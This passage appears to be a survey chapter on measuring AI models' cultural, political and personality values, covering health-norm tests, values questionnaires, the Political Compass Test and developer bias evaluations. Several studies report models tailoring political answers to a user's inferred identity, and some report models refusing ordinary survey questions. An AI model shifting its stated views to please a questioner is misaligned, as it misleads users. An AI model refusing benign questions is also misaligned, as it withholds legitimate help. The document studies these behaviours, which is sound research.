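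One Afghan user might want medication scheduled around the Ramadan fast, while another might not. Each user has a history of 18 conversations that hint at such preferences without naming the culture. The model receives this history and then answers 52 questions from health forums, for a total of 3,120 combinations of user and question. For each norm a user follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation for how a reply should accommodate that preference, then checked whether the reply did so.

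The researchers call success on norms the user follows "cultural sensitivity" and success on norms the user avoids "stereotype resistance".

| What the model receives | GPT-5.2, sensitivity | GPT-5.2, resistance | Gemini 2.5 Pro, sensitivity | Gemini 2.5 Pro, resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health question only | 3.5% | 47.3% | 2.1% | 38.2% |
| Question and past conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% | 4.9% | 45.3% |
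| The same, with an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 10.5% | 46.9% |
| The user's norms stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

With the past conversations, GPT-5.2 scored far higher on resisting stereotypes than on respecting customs. However, it scored 47.3% on resistance when it knew nothing about the user, and the conversations raised that by only 4.4 points. They lowered a Llama model's resistance score from 39.7% to 37.9%. Standard Western health advice doesn't tell people to defer to a family elder or balance "hot" and "cold" foods, so it suits a user who rejects those customs even when the model knows nothing about that user. Varadarajan and colleagues also attribute the high resistance scores to a Western default.

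A test can show that a model resists stereotypes only if it gives the model a reason to apply one. For example, it could compare the model's replies to two users who use the same greetings and religious references, where one follows a custom and the other has signalled that they don't. A model that gives both users the same generic advice would then get no credit for resisting stereotypes.

The sensitivity scores don't have this problem, and they are very low. Missed hints explain only part of the low scores, since GPT-5.2 followed just 22.2% of the recommendations even when the prompt stated the user's norms.

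Ignoring a norm is sometimes the right choice, however. The norms for Chinese users include stopping prescribed medicine once symptoms subside and putting off seeing a doctor until an illness interferes with daily life. A good reply might argue against both, and whether it would earn credit depends on the checklist GPT-5.2 wrote. GPT-5.2 also generated the past conversations and was one of the five models tested. On a sample of 50 replies, its verdicts agreed with two human annotators 64% and 62% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time.

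## Surveys of cultural values

A model can describe one country's customs accurately and still give answers that reflect another country's values. To measure a model's values, researchers usually give it a questionnaire that social scientists wrote for people and find the country whose answers are closest to the model's. They then call the model "aligned" with that country.

### From answers to a nearest country

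Two questionnaires are especially common. Since 1981, researchers have used the World Values Survey to ask people around the world about religion, family, politics and morality. The Values Survey Module, by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, has 24 questions that produce scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal). For example, respondents rate how important it is to have a boss they can respect in an ideal job, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance).

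*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) follows a typical recipe. The researchers ran Hofstede's survey 50 times on each model, because Hofstede recommends 50 respondents per population, and averaged the answers to each question. Each dimension combines four questions:

score = λ₁(Q₁ − Q₂) + λ₂(Q₃ − Q₄) + C

Q₁ to Q₄ are the average answers, λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights, and C is a constant that moves the scores into a convenient range. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores.

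In an example with invented figures, the weights for power distance are 35 and 25 and the constant is 24. A model's average answers to the four questions are 3.0, 2.6, 2.8 and 2.4, so its power distance score is 35 × (3.0 − 2.6) + 25 × (2.8 − 2.4) + 24 = 48. Its individualism score is 62.

| | Power distance | Individualism | Distance to country A | Distance to country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40 | 70 | | |
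| Country B | 60 | 50 | | |
| Model | 48 | 62 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| Model after a small shift | 52.2 | 62 | 12.2 + 8 = 20.2 | 7.8 + 12 = 19.8 |

The model is closer to country A at first. In the last row, it answers the first question one step higher in 6 of the 50 runs. This raises that question's average from 3.0 to 3.12 and makes country B the nearest, although the other seven averages are unchanged. Raising the constant from 24 to 29 would also make B the nearest, even with the same answers. The constant is set by convention, and it cancels out only if the model's score and the countries' scores include the same one.

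The other well-known method takes ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart and reduces the answers to two coordinates. One runs from survival values, which stress security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and participation. The other runs from traditional to secular values. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on this map, named after the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel, and found them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

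Either recipe will always produce a nearest country, even for a model that is far from all of them.

### Stability, extrapolability and steerability

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identified three assumptions behind such claims:

- Stability: the alignment belongs to the model, so it survives changes in presentation that leave the meaning alone.
- Extrapolability: alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts alignment with it on others.
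- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make a model answer as people from a given culture do.

They tested all three on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, which newer models have since replaced.

One study of stability used 180 survey questions with four-point scales and human answers from 15 countries. It reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", and varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its words. Either change often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's answers could therefore appear to shift from one country's values to another's because of the question's format.

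Khan and colleagues also tried a less direct method. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters as pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as one individualist and one collectivist. The models then gave a preference between the letters in each pair, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The researchers changed four features of this task.

| What changed | Size of the effect | Dimensions with a significant effect |
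|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters, or rating each alone | 0.025 to 0.168 | 3 of 6 |
| A scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.031 to 0.088 | 5 of 6 |
| Acting as hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 to 0.367 | 3 of 6 |
| Giving reasons, or only a rating | 0.015 to 0.770 | 3 of 6 |

The least trivial changes have the largest effects. Having to give reasons can change people's judgements too. The hiring manager prompt, unlike those for the other two roles, also described an organisation "focused on improvement and progress". The role had its largest effect on long-term versus short-term orientation, where a model sensibly following the prompt might well change its preference. A change in scale length is a weaker reason to answer differently, but its effects are small.

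Khan and colleagues did not check whether a model also prefers letters that express its stated values. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, came closer to such a check by turning ten World Values Survey topics into concrete choices. Instead of asking how important religion is, for example, they asked whether the model would support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They tested three small open models, and each model's position on the cultural map differed between the two methods. When asked directly, Llama refused up to 30% of the questions, and Qwen answered 40% of them with a 5 or 6 out of 10. With the scenarios, all three models moved towards secular and self-expression values.

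Some of that gap may come from the scenarios. For example, a devout member of a religious minority could easily support elective holidays. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both versions, their direct answers were significantly related to their scenario choices on only six of the ten topics.

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model answer Hofstede's survey as a typical person from each of its 13 countries. They sorted the countries into groups using all six dimensions, then repeated this with every smaller set of dimensions. With one or two dimensions, the groups matched those from all six little better than chance. With nearly all six, the agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of that rise would happen anyway, since five of the six dimensions contain most of the information in the full set.

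Real survey data from the same countries showed the same pattern, so this result is a reason not to draw conclusions from a few dimensions about either people or models. It also provides little evidence about any single model, because each country's answers came from only one of the five models.

To test steerability, the models answered the 180 questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the distance between different countries' answers. With a prompt that software had optimised using examples of real answers, the ratio was 1.94. People from another country were therefore a better guide to a nation's views than a model imitating that nation.

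The first ratio, 6.14, is hard to reconcile with the standard deviation of 0.114. If countries have that standard deviation on a typical question, two of them differ by about 0.16, and 6.14 times that is nearly the whole length of the scale. A model that answered at random would have a ratio of only about 2.3. The optimised prompt's ratio of 1.94 is more believable, but it is only slightly better than random answers.

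Khan and colleagues' last experiment tested the effect of a neutral option. They asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save the lives of people from one country or another, using pairs drawn from 11 countries. On a four-point scale, it favoured some nationalities, as in an earlier study of such choices by Mazeika and colleagues. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair. The neutral answer may be the model's considered view or a way to avoid the question, but because the ranking disappeared when the model could decline to choose, it is weak evidence that the model strongly prefers some nationalities.

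Khan and colleagues note that their own experiments are also narrow and that the three assumptions may hold in particular cases. They do not conclude that surveys of cultural values are useless, but they recommend that researchers register their methods in advance so that nobody can pick the format that gives the most striking result.

### Answers near the middle

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (April 2025), Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues had ten models answer Hofstede's survey as an average person from each of 20 countries, in 20 languages. The models' scores bunched near the middle of most dimensions whatever the country, while the countries' actual scores were much further apart.

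A distance score is distorted when a model gives similar answers for every country. If a model scores 50 on every dimension for every country, it will be a total of 10 points away from a country with real scores of 45 and 55, and 70 points away from a country with scores of 20 and 90. The model appears far better at representing the first country, although it gave the same answers for both. India had the smallest distance in the study because its real scores are close to the global average.

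Sukiennik and colleagues divide a country's distance from the global average by the models' distance from that country. A model that always gave the global average would get a ratio of 1 for every country, so 1 is a natural pass mark. The ratio was 1.99 for the United States and 1.13 for Germany, but it was below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries and lowest for Bangladesh, at 0.59. For those 15, the global average would have been more accurate than the models' answers when playing the country. Models from Chinese companies also matched the United States better than they matched China.

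Middling answers can also raise a model's score when researchers compare it with individuals. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten recent models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. The models answered as themselves, without imitating a country. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest average agreement with the respondents, at 0.745 and 0.708 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were also the two models that tended to choose the midpoint, which is never more than about half the scale away from any respondent's answer.

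### The national average as a yardstick

Because people within a country disagree, the average answer may describe few of them. If half the population rates the importance of God as 1 and the other half rates it as 10, the average is 5.5. A model that answers "5" would then look well aligned with the country, even though nobody there holds that view.

Wightman and colleagues found that a person's country explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in how closely individual respondents agreed with a model, depending on the model. Fifteen other characteristics, such as education, income and religion, explained about as much. Country and these characteristics together explained at most 42.8%, so people from the same country with similar backgrounds still differed widely in how closely they agreed with a model. For most models, country explained less on 21 questions about personal values,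 which leave out opinions on current issues.

National averages are still informative. The gap between the best- and worst-matched countries, Sweden and Bulgaria, was 0.090, larger than the gap between any two groups defined by a single characteristic. Adjusting for the make-up of each population barely reduced the differences between countries. But richer and more educated respondents agreed more with the models, and Muslims agreed less than any other group in the study. A model's closeness to Sweden's average would therefore not show how well it matches the views of a Muslim in Sweden.

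Distance from a national average is even less suitable as a measure for a single system that people in many countries use. No one set of answers can be close to every nation's average, and a model halfway between countries A and B in the example would be 20 points from each. A developer could reasonably want the model to understand the values of whoever is asking, or to keep its own views on religion out of the conversation, and the distance doesn't measure either. It would make more sense for an assistant built to speak for one country, though even there it would favour the majority.

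Asking a model to answer as a Nigerian tests its competence at representing Nigerians, whereas asking it for its own view is meant to test its disposition. A fairer standard for competence is how well the model reproduces the whole spread of a group's answers. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, applied this standard to 2,420 groups in 59 countries and found that models simulate people from wealthier countries more accurately.

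Even a model that matches every average may combine opinions in ways that people don't. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested this with 143 questions from the World Values Survey. In one setting, a small Mistral model came within 0.022 of the American averages. By the same measure, the United States and Britain were 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran were 0.069 apart. Libovický also compared the correlations between answers, such as the tendency of people who want a larger role for religion to hold traditional views of motherhood. On that measure, the model was 1.62 away from Americans, while no two of the human populations were more than 0.95 apart. When the model always gave its most probable answer instead of answers sampled at random, its distance from the American averages rose from 0.022 to 0.188.

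### Relative differences and averaging over prompts

One advantage of surveys over most other tests of values is that tens of thousands of people have answered the same questions under controlled conditions. Defenders of surveys can also accept that a model's exact position is unreliable and claim only relative differences, for example that models lean towards self-expression more than most countries do. Averaging answers over many wordings of each question should cancel much of the noise. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used between 6 and 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey question and reports that this made the results more stable.

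Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested this defence directly. They gave 12 models the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map under 30 prompts, which varied in tone and in how they described the respondent, and compared the results with those of 88 countries. Under neutral prompts, all ten models that they could place on the map fell in its self-expression half, including models from China. This replicated the broad lean that Tao and colleagues had found.

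The exact positions did not. A friendlier or more combative tone moved one model by up to 2.4 units, about as far as the distance between some countries. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over prompts) / spread between models

In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the ratio was above 1, meaning noise outweighed the differences between models. This weakens the defence less than it seems to, because the ratio describes a single answer, and averaging over 30 prompts would shrink purely random noise to less than a fifth of its size. The ratio also rises when models agree with one another, so it can be high even where they share a clear lean. However, averaging doesn't remove the effect of tone, because both unusual tones pushed the models in the same direction on average. The result therefore depends on which tones the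 researcher included.

Two models could not be given a position. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, refused to answer the one on national pride. The prompts told the models to answer as human beings, often as average or typical ones, so the lean may reflect how the models represent a typical person, which may differ from the values they express in conversation.

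A test that doesn't use national averages gives some support for a broad cultural lean. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten pieces of advice, one written to suit each of ten cultural regions. Every model picked the Nordic advice most often, on average 20.2% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. But another language model had written all the advice, so the way it worded the Nordic advice may have influenced the choices. Advice for Sub-Saharan Africa came third, narrowly ahead of advice for English-speaking countries, which doesn't fit a simple preference for the West.

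Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, examined relative differences between countries by having two small open models answer 42 questions in the role of real respondents from 30 countries. For the better model, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 when the prompt gave only age and gender, and 0.52 when it added the country's name. Further details about the respondent did not consistently improve the results. The model also ranked countries backwards on 10 of the 13 questions whose scale ran in the opposite direction to the wording. Most of these reversals disappeared when the prompt stated in words what the two ends of the scale meant.

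A larger model may do better. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), Claude's averages for the 27 countries of the European Union correlated with the real averages at 0.63 to 0.70 on three measures. Correlations of this size are high enough to rank countries roughly, but the estimated levels were inaccurate. Wang also tried estimating each country's answer without a language model, by averaging its neighbours' answers. This method ranked countries about as well as the simulation, with less than a third of the error in the estimated levels.

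## The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test, which many researchers have used to measure language models' politics, is a quiz that has been online since 2001. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Only a Little to the Left* that its makers have published little about how they developed the questions or whom they tested them on. Surveys of cultural values, by contrast, at least come with answers from large samples of people.

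### The quiz and its score

The test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" and "all authority should be questioned". They cover the economy, personal values, wider society, religion, sex and attitudes to one's own country. For each statement the respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum turns the answers into two scores from −10 to 10, one running from the economic left to the right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. The scores place the respondent at a point in one of four quadrants.

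The website does not publish its scoring weights, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked them out by submitting 372 sets of random answers and recording the scores. Eighteen statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Random answers score at the centre on average, so a model that answers at random can score as a centrist, although a single random attempt typically lands about 2 points from the centre on the economic axis.

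A model that gives the same answer to every statement can appear to have an ideology. According to Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction, a model that always picks "strongly disagree" scores 4.36 on the authoritarian side. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, coded the statements by hand and counted 25 right-coded and 10 left-coded ones on the social axis, which would push the same model's score in the opposite direction. The two studies can't both be right about the direction, but both imply that constant disagreement does not produce a neutral score.

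Researchers gave the test to models because millions of people ask chatbots about politics, and a consistent slant in the answers could influence users. The test is also quick to run and places a model on the same map as well-known politicians. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, 2024) found 12 articles from January 2023 to February 2024 that used the test on language models. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and the title of the earliest described ChatGPT's orientation as "pro-environmental, left-libertarian". Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. Only three did any robustness checks beyond repeating the same prompt.

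### Answers with and without pressure

Röttger and colleagues then ran the test themselves in January 2024 on ten models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models are now outdated, but the experiment changed how researchers discuss such scores.

The researchers first showed each model a statement and the four options without telling it to choose. Three of the four OpenAI versions never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave only one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to 75.8% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. The model refused to answer at all in only six.

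The researchers then added pressure in four steps, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 now gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, but GPT-4 still gave few or none. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned a lost job.

GPT-3.5 therefore had a position on the compass only because researchers made it take one. Presenting both sides is a legitimate way to answer a political question, but the test cannot record that answer. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o likewise favoured some nationalities over others only when it had no neutral option.

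Röttger and colleagues next reworded the opening question in ten ways for the two most compliant models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's did on 14. GPT-3.5's overall position moved by about 3 points, from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 map. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings.

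Finally, the researchers removed the options and asked for free text, such as a blog post or an opinion piece, that took a clear stance on the statement. GPT-4 labeled each text as agreeing or disagreeing, and its labels matched human readers' labels almost perfectly. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under most wordings in the multiple-choice version but disagreed under most wordings in free text. Mistral did the same on 23 statements. No statement changed from disagreement to agreement.

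That one-sidedness suggests politics is only part of the explanation. A model may be more willing to tick "agree" than to write an essay in favour of something, whatever the topic. On the social axis, most of the changes (85% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for Mistral) made the model look more libertarian. Based on Törnberg and Schimmel's count, this is what would happen if a model simply agreed less. The free-text answers weren't stable either. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 argued both for and against 13 of the statements, and Mistral did so for 10.

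Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the way people are likely to use them, checking robustness every time, and making local claims. A local claim might be that a model tends to favour lower taxes when it writes opinion pieces, rather than that it is right-wing. *IssueBench* (2025) follows this advice with 2.49 million prompts that ask for help writing about 212 political issues drawn from real conversations between users and chatbots.

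### Evidence that models are consistent

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, came to a more favourable conclusion. They had GPT-4 write questions on topics from euthanasia to national parks, about 8,000 in all including paraphrases and translations. They then checked whether a model took the same side

- when the question was in different words
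- on related questions about the same topic
- in multiple choice and in free text
- in English, Chinese, German and Japanese

Models with at least 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were fairly consistent in all four respects. In the first two, where the researchers also tested people, the models were at least as consistent as the people. On a scale where 0 means identical answers and about 0.46 means a complete reversal, Llama 3 70B's average inconsistency across related questions was 0.19, compared with 0.29 for 84 people. The comparison on paraphrases, if anything, favored the people, because each person saw all the versions of a question and could remember an earlier answer.

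These results are compatible with most of what Röttger and colleagues found. The large effects of paraphrasing came from GPT-3.5 and a model with 7 billion parameters, and Moore and colleagues suggest that larger models may be less affected. A model that is consistent on average can also still reverse its answers on particular topics. Llama 3's inconsistency was 0 on women's rights but around 0.4, close to the maximum, on euthanasia. The Political Compass Test contains many contested statements, and Röttger and colleagues likewise found that the contradictions were concentrated in a subset of the statements.

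The two teams also recorded multiple-choice answers differently. Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities of the option letters, which hides refusals. Their results therefore show that a large model usually picks the same side when it has to pick one. Röttger and colleagues showed that many models declined to pick a side when they were not forced to.

The studies do conflict over free text. Moore and colleagues found models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and free-text answers, but the two models that Röttger and colleagues tested reversed their answers on about a third of the statements. Size may also explain this difference, but neither study isolated its effect.

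### Further training on neutral text

If compass scores reflected a political outlook, fine-tuning a model (training it a little more) on unrelated material should not change them. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this on four small open models in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*. They fine-tuned each model on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks, such as summarising and answering questions. They then ran nearly 2,700 compass tests with different prompts and settings.

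Technical settings, such as the randomness of the model's word choices, hardly affected the scores, but prompt wording and fine-tuning often did. Across both axes, fine-tuning on neutral datasets shifted the score significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons, and fine-tuning on political datasets did so in 24.

Kamal and colleagues note that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae. But fine-tuning can change how a model follows instructions, including those on answer format, so its score may change even if the views it would express elsewhere don't. The number of significant shifts is also a poor measure of their size. On one task, the shift in Gemma's social score was borderline significant after neutral training (p = 0.04) and highly significant after political training (p below 10⁻¹³). The experiment therefore shows that a model's score can change without a change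 in its politics, but it leaves open whether political text has a larger effect.

### The lean that remains

Faulborn and colleagues tried to measure political lean without these weaknesses. They took 27 political statements from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and added the 62 from the Political Compass Test for comparison. Each statement had three versions: the original, a rewording, and one expressing the opposite political position. They paired each version with ten different openings, which made 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models answered each prompt three times, giving 88,110 responses.

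Nine of the ten openings let the model answer freely. The researchers trained a smaller program to detect the stance of each response, and discarded about a third of the data because the program was not confident enough. For the left-wing statements and then for the right-wing ones, they subtracted the share of responses that disagreed from the share that agreed, and combined the results:

bias = (net agreement with the right − net agreement with the left) / 2

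The scale runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements, disagrees with 20% and is neutral on the rest, so its net agreement is 0.4. It agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, so its net agreement with those is −0.2. Its bias is (−0.2 − 0.4)/2 = −0.3. A model that agrees with everything scores 0, so the measure removes the effect of a habit of agreeing, which can distort compass scores.

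No model scored clearly on the right. Models trained to follow instructions and hold conversations leaned left, while the versions without that training scored close to 0. GPT-4 was also near the centre, and even the most left-leaning model was only moderately left-wing. The compass exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5, partly because of how individual statements were worded. GPT-3.5 agreed with a compass statement that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support, and with a survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. The first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing, although many voters would agree with both statements.

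The same lean appears in newer models. Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, format and other features for each setup. Most leaned left-libertarian on average, though the instructions, language and answer format all changed the scores considerably.

In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel gave the compass to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the researchers' own scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right), all six scored between −1.23 and −0.42. When the researchers began each question with the words "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", five of the six scored right of centre. GPT-5, for example, went from −1.07 to 0.47. The researchers also tested both conservative and progressive introductions on a larger set of US survey questions. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat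 changed the answers much less than introducing them as a conservative Republican.

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that models adapt their answers to who the questioner appears to be, and by default answer as if to a left-leaning academic. When asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time with no introduction, and 19% of the time when the user was introduced with "As a conservative Republican". That phrase could also be read as an instruction to play a conservative, and the researchers accept that this probably explains some of the shift. Introducing the user as an ordinary American or a retiree moved the answers less than a tenth as far as the conservative introduction did, so the left lean is not just a reaction to academics, even if a partisan user can easily reverse it.

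Personas have a similar effect. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models take the test as 200,000 invented people. The largest models' answers covered up to 49% of the map. The researchers kept the fixed options because they needed more than 260 million answers, too many to collect as free text. This is a reasonable use of the test, because comparing a model with itself under different prompts doesn't require the centre of the map to mean anything.

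A model that leans left or right on general statements may also not do so on specific policies. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates, and had them vote on Swiss referendums. The models leaned left on the questionnaire but were closest to centrist parties on the referendums. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, both progressive and conservative ones, which looks more like caution about change than a left or right position.

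### How developers measure political bias

The companies that make chatbots have moved to open-ended tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises the compass and similar tests for covering only a narrow slice of everyday use. Its replacement has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic that range from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. GPT-5 grades each reply from 0 to 1 for five faults:

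- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to engage without good reason

o3 had the worst average bias score, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angrily worded liberal questions drew more bias than angrily worded conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users show signs of political bias. This figure is low partly because it counts all replies, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics.

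Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests. A model might get one request to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and another to argue for the Republicans', and a grader checks whether both replies are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. A model would score badly if it wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The test also records refusals and how often replies acknowledge opposing views. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

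Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded both itself and its competitors. It agreed with GPT-5's grades on 92% of individual pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But the test conditions were unequal because Claude ran with its usual standing instructions, which include directions on political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with no standing instructions.

Törnberg and Schimmel tested three of the same models. Llama 4 was closest to the centre of the compass, at −0.42, but was by far the least even-handed in Anthropic's test. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored much further left, between −1.10 and −1.18, yet treated the two sides far more equally. Three models tested under different conditions can't establish a general pattern, but they show that a score near the centre of the compass doesn't guarantee balanced help. A model can also pick left-wing options when it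 has to choose and still write equally good speeches for both parties.

Political neutrality also involves more than even-handedness. *IssueBench* points out that on some issues people would want a model to take a consistent stance, and a test that rewards equal treatment could penalise it for that. Both companies' tests also focus on American politics, and Anthropic's assesses only one reply at a time.

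The US Office of Management and Budget's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires federal agencies to write two principles, truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality", into new contracts for language models, but it doesn't specify a test for political neutrality. The memo carries out an executive order from July 2025. At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and for a way to report biased output. Agencies that want more evidence can request the vendor's own bias evaluations, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts. These could include a Political Compass score, which the memo doesn't rule out. An acquisition letter from the Department of Energy (2026) repeats the requirement to enforce the two principles. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal publication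 Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

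## Personality and value questionnaires

Personality and value questionnaires have decades of published research on people behind them, which the Political Compass Test lacks.

Most personality questionnaires measure the Big Five, which are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). A typical Likert item is "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and agreement counts towards extraversion.

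To measure values, researchers mostly use the work of psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes ten basic values such as benevolence, power, security and hedonism. Each item in his Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person, for example someone who thinks it is important to have new ideas and be creative. Respondents rate how much the person is like them on a six-point scale. For this example, a high rating counts towards the value of self-direction.

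In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning for giving such questionnaires to models. Models learn from texts that contain traces of their many authors' personalities and values. A model may pick up these traits, "metaphorically speaking", and they may then influence what it writes. If so, developers could use a cheap questionnaire to foresee problems with a model's behaviour before anyone uses it.

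### Questionnaire scores and generated posts

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the most thorough case that the scores are valid. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in December 2025. Cambridge Judge Business School, one of the institutions involved, announced the work in *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), which called the method the "first scientifically validated personality test framework" for chatbots.

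The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. Reliability and validity statistics require many respondents, so they used each model to simulate 1,250. They did this by combining 50 short self-descriptions, such as one of an animal shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli, with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the scale.

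Models trained to follow instructions did well. Flan-PaLM 62B's reliability coefficients averaged in the mid to high 0.90s, while those of the version without that training ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. In the best models, GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90. Higher agreeableness was also linked to lower aggression, as it is in people.

All of these results come from comparing questionnaires with other questionnaires. Serapio-García and colleagues recognised this problem and also examined how the models write. They told four models to be, for example, "extremely" talkative or "a bit" silent, with nine levels for each trait. With each prompt, a model took the questionnaire and separately wrote social media posts, from which a program estimated the author's personality. The questionnaire scores and the program's estimates correlated at 0.67 on average,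 compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

The prompt can explain that correlation on its own. A model told to be extremely anxious gives anxious answers and also writes posts full of words like "stressed" and "nervous", so the two could match whatever the model is like without the prompt. The level named in the prompt correlated with the posts at 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model, so the questionnaire probably added little information beyond the prompt. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the prompts ranged from extremely low to extremely high, and a wider range raises a correlation.

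The experiment is good evidence of competence, since the larger models could maintain an assigned personality across two different tasks. It provides little evidence of how a model behaves when nobody assigns it one.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

A respondent can produce consistent scores while paying little attention to the items. Some people agree with almost anything, so questionnaire makers reverse some items to detect this. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the neuroticism score, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. A worrier agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, but someone who simply favours high numbers on the response scale agrees with both.

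Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this to separate a trait from a response bias, which is a leaning towards one end of the scale whatever the item says:

trait = midpoint + (average on normal items − average on reversed items) / 2

bias = (average on normal items + average on reversed items) / 2 − midpoint

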